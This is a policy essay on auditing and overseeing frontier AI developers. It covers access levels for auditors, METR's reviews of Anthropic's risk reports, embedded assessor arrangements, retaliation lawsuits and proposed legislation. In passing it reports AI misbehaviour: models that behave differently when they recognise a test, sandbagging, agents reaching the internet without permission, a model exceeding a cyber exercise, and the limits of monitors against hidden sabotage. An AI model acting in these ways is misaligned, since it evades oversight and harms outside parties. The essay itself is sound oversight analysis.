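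*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that any audit needs at least query access, because querying gives concrete evidence about the actual system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claimed that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Later evidence has undermined that claim. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, describes work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being tested affects how they behave.

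Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work, but it is right. Prompting a finished model would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

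When Casper and colleagues wrote, most publicly known voluntary audits of leading models were black-box. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to show outsiders training records, transcripts and information about unreleased models. The companies and their critics now argue mainly about the terms of that access.

### The ladder of access

The table lists types of access roughly in order, from the least burdensome for a company to those that require the most trust. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering.

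| Access | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the company's argument makes sense | Whether the evidence is complete |
| Internal documents | Whether public statements match what staff knew | Whether staff missed something |
| Interviews | Who made a decision, and why | How a model behaves |
| Querying the model | Whether it refuses a particular request | Whether some other prompt gets round the refusal |
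| Models without safeguards | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | How often the safeguards fail |
| Logs and reasoning traces | What agents did in recorded runs | Runs that nobody recorded, and future behaviour |
| Weights and internals | Whether retraining brings out a hidden ability | How the company uses the model |
| Observation of internal use | Whether staff follow procedures and act on alerts | Rare failures that don't happen while someone is watching |

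A higher level of access doesn't include the levels below it. For example, an investigator with a complete copy of a model's weights still wouldn't know who read the June alert.

Internal documents can change the meaning of a published report even when nobody has lied. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in the private version of the report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

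Removing a model's safeguards lets testers see behaviour that the safeguards might otherwise block. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%), and it applies only to that exercise. Someone testing Anthropic's public product would have encountered those safeguards.

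An investigator who can't read every log has to check how the company searched them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

An investigator might want to check the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan discarded. If they read 3,000 of these at random and found no incidents, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, which would still allow for up to 472,000 transcripts with incidents. A better test would be to plant altered copies of known incidents in the logs and see how many the search caught. For that, the investigator would need access to the search system as well as the files.

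Observing internal use can reveal failures that have little to do with the model's behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself. Testing the public product would not have revealed it, but someone checking which filters were running on internal systems might have found it in the first week.

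### Working through one claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models is low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report breaks this claim into eight smaller ones. The main ones are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment the company has not noticed is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

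An investigator could put rough numbers on such an argument. Say there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, a 4% chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%, or one in 40. So it matters a great deal whether the company relies on good safeguards or on the model being too weak to do much harm.

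An investigator who demanded documents could learn a lot about the safeguards, including which internal uses the company monitors, how often the monitoring caught planted misbehaviour in the company's own tests, and how long staff took to look at alerts. Drafts and emails would show whether anyone inside the company disagreed with the rating. Anthropic gave itself a worse rating in August than in February, so an investigator would also want to know what changed.

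The documents could not show how well the monitoring works against a model that is trying to hide. To measure that, testers would have to stage secret sabotage in a safe environment and count how many attempts the monitor caught. If they made 60 attempts and the monitor caught them all, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar attempts. A clever model might still use a method the testers had not thought of.

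To test claims about hidden abilities, an investigator also needs to be able to retrain the model. A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Investigators can check for this by briefly training the model on good answers and seeing whether its score rises more than so little training could explain.

A model's hidden aims are the hardest thing to check, and no existing test can rule them out. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An investigator might get some good ideas from this review but shouldn't count it as an independent opinion.

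### METR's review

METR assessed this part of Anthropic's report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the assessment as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so their access went no further than internal documents. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

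Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards.

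METR's other reviews of Anthropic in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In May, METR agreed with an earlier Anthropic conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low, but only because other evidence about the model had appeared since. It found the evidence Anthropic had originally given inadequate. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

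These reviews are good evidence that outside scrutiny finds real mistakes, but weaker evidence that the models were safe, because METR depended on what Anthropic chose to write down.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such assessors, and on 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

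Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to a Japanese report by Akinai (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. A month later, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave each a narrower job.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
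| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk team | A set topic for each group |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce's pilot, four months for Apollo's |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Groups write their own reports, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Confidential information | Confidential information |

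Apollo's six staff will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.

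These jobs are useful, but they are not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz sensibly welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors while pointing out that OpenAI had not kept its promise.

Critics were especially unhappy about access to staff. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale research group, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships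 over time.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This would prevent a false rumour from becoming a published finding, but it would also let OpenAI keep a true account out of the report if no document supported it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

The worst restriction is that Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about unreleased models, though it will get access to at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but the public won't see them.

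Anthropic's written terms are better, but it has also used its right to redact heavily. Between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using unreleased models' scores, internal training data and conversations with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since faster competitors might make AI more dangerous, but a company protecting its lead would also want to withhold that information.

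METR could at least publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights help readers decide how much to trust a report, but readers still can't check the hidden evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing. OpenAI can also let its pilots expire and choose not to renew them. Anthropic's commitment is more open-ended, but no statute requires either company to keep its assessors.

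### What officials have that assessors lack

An official with legal powers can compel a developer to answer. If a developer refuses access to a model, a private assessor such as METR can only complain, but the European Commission can order an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. Lying to a US federal investigator is a crime, while misleading a private assessor usually isn't. Officials can also demand records from contractors and former employees, and can question a company that has never invited an assessor.

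Embedded assessors have some advantages over an agency like the FTC. They know what a suspicious transcript looks like, and they can ask an engineer about it the same afternoon instead of waiting for lawyers to negotiate a written answer. They can also publish findings that the agency would normally have to keep confidential. The FTC's plan to question METR would let officials use some of the assessors' expertise.

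FTC lawyers would need technical help to judge whether a monitoring test was sound. METR might judge it well, but has no way to find out whether the company left out an embarrassing test. A law could combine technical expertise with legal power by giving assessors a right of access and letting a regulator choose them, much as British financial regulators do when they order a skilled-person review.

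### Who pays the auditor?

A company that pays its own auditor can reward a favorable report with more work. The best evidence that this matters is from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and their co-author found that ordinary auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit on particles in the air, when 59% actually did.

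The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder because misalignment is harder to measure than smoke. But random assignment and a central fund would work just as well for AI if there were enough qualified auditors.

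Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI pays the computing costs. METR says it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A group with that much money can more easily risk offending a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to return.

Personal ties are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

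Gyges is right about the authority. The charge of bias is less convincing after October, when METR published an assessment that Anthropic probably disliked. Still, outsiders can't see what METR decided not to pursue. Strict rules against personal ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because the field is small and its members have often worked or lived together. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which seem a reasonable compromise for now.

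The shortage of experts is just as serious. Six assessors who each read 500 transcripts a day would need more than eight years to read the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged.

### Keeping the material safe

Auditors who hold a developer's secrets become targets for theft. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but future attackers might, and a developer cannot take back stolen model weights.

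Casper and colleagues proposed ways to reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor can run any test on a model through software that prevents them from copying the weights, which gives most of the benefit of white-box access. The most sensitive work can take place in a secure room on the developer's premises, and contracts can include penalties for leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to bring assessors on site.

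When assessors work on the company's computers, the company may be able to see which files they open. This hardly matters in a friendly review, but in an investigation of suspected wrongdoing, the company would learn where to expect trouble. Officials would therefore want their own copies of the relevant logs early on.

### Standards for an audit

Readers need to know how much an auditor checked before giving approval. Accountants distinguish between "reasonable assurance", in which they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are right, and "limited assurance", in which they state only that they noticed nothing wrong. METR's October review was closer to limited assurance, as METR made clear when it described the access it had.

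Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system and resembles the outside testing that developers already used. Level 4 is continuous checking that would work even if the company was trying to deceive the auditor, and it would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

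The scale is useful because it distinguishes a two-week test from a year of inspection, which a company could otherwise describe with the same word. Regulators still have to decide which level to require. A low level might be enough for a claim that a company publishes its test results on time. A claim that a powerful unreleased model poses no catastrophic risk should require a much higher level, but the techniques for level 4 aren't fully developed yet.

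Other standards concern how auditors work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public reports. This makes it harder for a company to switch to a vaguer claim after a bad result. Transluce will use AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions, to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

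According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's own published principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but much less sense for a finding that staff ignored an alert, because publishing that would not help attackers. A good standard would set a fixed limit on delays and require the company to explain what harm earlier publication would cause.

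## Can investigations be misused, or discourage disclosure?

An official who can demand a company's records can use that power to punish a critic. Even a fair investigation can discourage disclosure if companies learn that anything they admit will lead to a subpoena.

### Has the government singled out Anthropic?

Anthropic's complaint of unfair treatment arose from its contract with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

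On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Formal letters followed in early March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received this designation before.

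Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned of hidden backdoors, but nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting the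 company of sabotage.

The government argued that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without consequences, and that it acted only when he refused its terms. Lin replied that similar restrictions had applied for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This worry applies even without a backdoor, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still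 open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts disagreed about motive, but Lin was also considering much broader measures. Concern about weapons systems could justify keeping Claude out of them, but it can't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor couldn't use it for payroll. The evidence of retaliation is therefore strong for the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, but contested for the narrower exclusion from military systems.

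The evidence about the FTC is much weaker. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company's stock-market filing warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". But *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) pointed out that companies routinely include such warnings about government policy. The warning reflects the fears of Anthropic's lawyers and is poor evidence of what officials intended.

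Anthropic is the only company the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony, and Curi wrote that this focus "appears to confirm" Anthropic's warning. But people at other AI companies received them too, and the FTC had sent its first document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI together, in requests of about the same length. The FTC says it is concerned about harm to consumers, and Anthropic has admitted that its models broke into outsiders' systems, so the agency has a real subject to investigate.

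The June export-control letter had already raised the same suspicion. Just Security suggested that Commerce could dispel it by explaining the threat and what would fix it. The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month is some evidence against the theory that officials cared only about Anthropic. The public record contains good evidence that the White House and the Pentagon punished Anthropic in February and March, but not that the FTC is doing the same.

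### What *Media Matters v. FTC* established

Courts usually give the FTC a lot of freedom to investigate, but they recently stopped it once on free-speech grounds. They have also blocked state investigations. In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, reported that advertisements on X appeared beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. Judges blocked both demands as probable retaliation.

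On 20 May 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page civil investigative demand for twenty categories of material, including the group's budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources, and its communications with other organisations that track misinformation. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against letting the FTC enforce it during an appeal.

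To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company or person must show that:

1. they engaged in speech that the Constitution protects;
2. the government did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again;
3. the speech caused the government to do it.

Only the third point was in dispute. The majority relied on the breadth of the demand and on hostile remarks by people whom the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had hired or met. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson himself had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. The FTC also didn't state in the demand what conduct it was investigating or which law that conduct might have broken, although Congress requires both.

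In dissent, Judge Justin Walker pointed out that the article was 18 months old and never mentioned the FTC. The agency had also sent demands to 16 other organisations in the same inquiry into advertising boycotts. The majority replied that the FTC had not shown those demands were equally broad.

Normally, someone who objects to an FTC demand must wait until the agency asks a court to enforce it. The majority allowed an earlier challenge because the demand was already doing harm. Other groups had stopped talking to Media Matters, and its editors had held back a story about the FTC. In spring 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously recognised that subpoenas can cause First Amendment harm in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, a case involving an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. Media Matters promptly argued that the ruling supported its own case (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says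 Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

The courts never reached a final decision on the FTC's motives. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) records that the agency withdrew its demand to Media Matters on 16 April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its case on 4 May, after the FTC agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. The FTC also withdrew a demand to NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, but NewsGuard had already handed over more than 41,000 pages.

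Anthropic would find it harder to win a case like this. OpenAI received a similar demand, and the FTC could argue that it would have investigated the escaped agents whatever Anthropic had said. The *Media Matters* judges also stressed how unusual the facts of that case were. Still, Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety are protected speech, and it could cite Trump's attacks, since the majority was willing to consider hostility from outside the FTC.

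### Can the law make a company describe its risks?

The First Amendment also limits what the government can force a company to say. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that require a company to express an opinion.

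In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children, because the requirement forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. The court ruled this way even though the reports were confidential. The same court blocked a California rule requiring social networks to explain how they defined terms like hate speech and extremism.

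A developer could use these rulings against state laws that require it to assess catastrophic risk. The state would reply that it is asking about product safety, which is more like asking about a car's brakes than about extremism. That is a decent argument, but a legislature can reduce the legal risk by asking for facts, such as how many agents reached an outside computer last month, rather than the chance that the next model causes a disaster, which is for now largely a matter of opinion.

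Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A law forcing a competitor that disagrees to print the same sentence would be much harder to defend. A subpoena for existing test records is less of a problem, because the company only has to hand over what its staff have already written.

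### How an investigation can punish openness

Investigators learned of many of the 2026 incidents from the companies. No regulator ordered Anthropic's first search of its test runs, and the company itself reported the visa forms and the false police tip. Some disclosures were less voluntary. OpenAI, for example, identified its agents only after Hugging Face announced the breach.

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that outsiders have a 20% chance of finding, and disclosing it would lead to an investigation that costs the developer $50 million. A company that cares only about money will stay silent unless getting caught would cost more than $250 million, since 20% of $250 million is $50 million. California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million. If better outside monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the threshold would fall to $100 million. Regulators could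 also reduce what an investigation costs companies that report their own incidents. If that cost were only $10 million, the threshold would be $50 million even with a 20% chance of discovery.

A company can also avoid deciding whether to disclose incidents by not looking for them. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its transcripts may have nothing to report. Any protection for reports therefore needs to come with a duty to search for incidents.

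Fear of investigators can also change what people write down. In the earlier Texas case, judges accepted that Media Matters had reasonably avoided creating material it might have to hand over. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who work on cyberattack cases and found that lawyers often tell technical investigators not to write a report, because opponents could use it in court. If AI companies did the same, they would lose the best explanation of how their agents escaped. The FTC's plan to question METR could also make engineers less frank with outside assessors.

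AI companies have shown no sign of this chilling effect so far, though nobody can count undisclosed incidents. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in mid-October, two weeks after the FTC confirmed its investigation, and both companies then let in embedded assessors.

### What aviation does about it

In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

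NASA removes the names from safety reports and circulates the lessons. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, acted unintentionally and had no recent violations. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and others have filed about two million reports. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but so much else has changed that it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

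The FAA also goes easier on airlines that disclose their own violations, sometimes with bad results. In March 2007, Southwest admitted that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying them. The planes made another 1,451 flights before Southwest finished the checks, which found cracks in six of them. Leniency should depend on stopping the dangerous activity first, so an AI developer that reported an escape while the same test was still running would not deserve it.

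Leniency seems to work best when companies also fear getting caught. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives fines for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or penalised them, and that those that did later had fewer accidental toxic releases. An active FTC might therefore encourage disclosure, provided it treats companies that disclose incidents better than those that hide them.

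Confidentiality rules can protect a report while still letting regulators penalise the company for what the report describes. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure stops regulators from using information they got only from a company's report to penalise that company, but they can still act on evidence they find elsewhere. A similar rule for AI would sometimes let a careless developer escape a fine, but it should not let the developer hide what happened from victims.

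Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation because there are only about five large American developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide who wrote it. It therefore matters even more who receives the reports, and the government's current plan gets this wrong. Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic hostile, is building the Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting system, and Ferguson is another of the Force's leaders. Both may handle the reports fairly, but Anthropic has reason to hesitate before reporting to them. Companies would report more frankly to a technical agency with no power to punish them.

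### Safeguards and what they cost

**Written criteria** for opening a case would make it harder for officials to target companies for their opinions. An agency might commit to opening a case whenever an agent enters an outsider's computer without permission. This takes little time, but companies could learn to stay just outside the criteria, so officials would need to be able to open other cases if they recorded their reasons. Judges could then check those reasons. Judge Lin faulted the Pentagon because nothing in its file showed that it had considered less drastic measures, as the law required.

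**Equal demands** on comparable companies would make favouritism easier to spot. The FTC could send the same core questions to all frontier developers, then ask more about particular incidents. But it would have several times as many documents to read, and companies not yet under suspicion would get advance warning. Identical treatment would also be unreasonable when one company has had a much worse breach than another.

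Independent commissioners were once the FTC's main internal check. Congress limited each party to three of the five seats, so a member of the other party could object in public. This arrangement slowed decisions and made leaks more likely, but it was useful. Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* means Congress can't protect their successors from being fired at will. A new law could still give seats to both parties, but commissioners without that protection are a weak check on the president.

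**Judicial review** is much more dependable but slow. Sooknanan blocked the Media Matters demand after 87 days, and the FTC took another eight months to withdraw it. Anthropic waited six months for Lin's full ruling, and says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Early challenges can also delay a legitimate investigation while a dangerous test continues. Courts could reduce that risk by ordering a company to preserve its records while they decide, and by hearing urgent cases within days.

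Publishing the outcomes of investigations would let outsiders compare how an agency treats different companies. If the FTC issued a short statement whenever it closed a case, its investigations would be less secret, and a company that had done nothing wrong could be embarrassed. The agency could leave out trade secrets and hacking methods, and wait until a security hole was fixed. It could publish some information much sooner, such as the number of demands sent to each developer and the legal grounds for each demand. That information would have answered many of the questions about Anthropic's treatment in October without helping hackers.

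## What new oversight bodies and powers have been proposed?

In early December 2026, Congress had several frontier AI bills pending and had passed none of them. Any that don't become law before the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, but the new Congress will probably start from these drafts. House Democrats have also planned a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

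### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, a revision of the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
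- A **large** frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must register, publish a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A **very large** frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a reviewer, licensed by Commerce, to assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough.

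A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the reviewers and, unlike California, set minimum standards for the frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act also defines incidents more broadly than California's law, which counts losing control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The bill counts any loss of control, which would very likely include the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission a month before the alert of 27 June, and a regulator could argue that the 72 hours began then. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company might argue that it never lost control of an agent it could still switch off.

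The licensed reviewers would get much better access than OpenAI gives its embedded assessors. A developer would have to give them access to its staff, systems and unredacted records, including those for models it uses only internally. At least every six months, the reviewers would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not tone down a draft first. Commerce could order an extra review after an incident.

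However, the developer would choose its own reviewer, and reviewers would depend on a handful of very large developers for work. In Gujarat, pollution auditors chosen by the plants they audited often underreported emissions. Commerce could revoke a bad reviewer's licence, which should help. But the bill also protects reviewers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

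Reviewers must also apply an odd standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with an expected $10 billion of catastrophic harm would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion, even if strangers bore most of the harm. Nobody can estimate either number well, so two honest reviewers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

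A developer that breaks these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Hiding one incident for 30 days could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

### Stopping a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of a catastrophe is much like California's. The process has four steps:

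1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this in an emergency by explaining why in writing.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show the company the evidence behind the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings and publish it, leaving out sensitive details. It lasts 90 days and is renewable.
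4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is much fairer than the letter Anthropic received on 12 June. The bill would also make this process the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could try to get round that limit by giving another reason for a restriction, such as foreign spying.

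The bill's main flaw here is that courts could not review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A ban as short as the 18-day one on Anthropic's Fable could begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence supported it.

The power would also have done little to stop the Hugging Face breach. The known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so an official who heard about the June alert could have asked questions but probably couldn't have halted the test.

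### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the Great American AI Act would have, but the override would be permanent instead of lasting three years. States could no longer set their own rules for developers on safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports, which would remove most of California's and New York's AI safety laws. General consumer laws and rules protecting children would survive. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, but California's would probably survive too.

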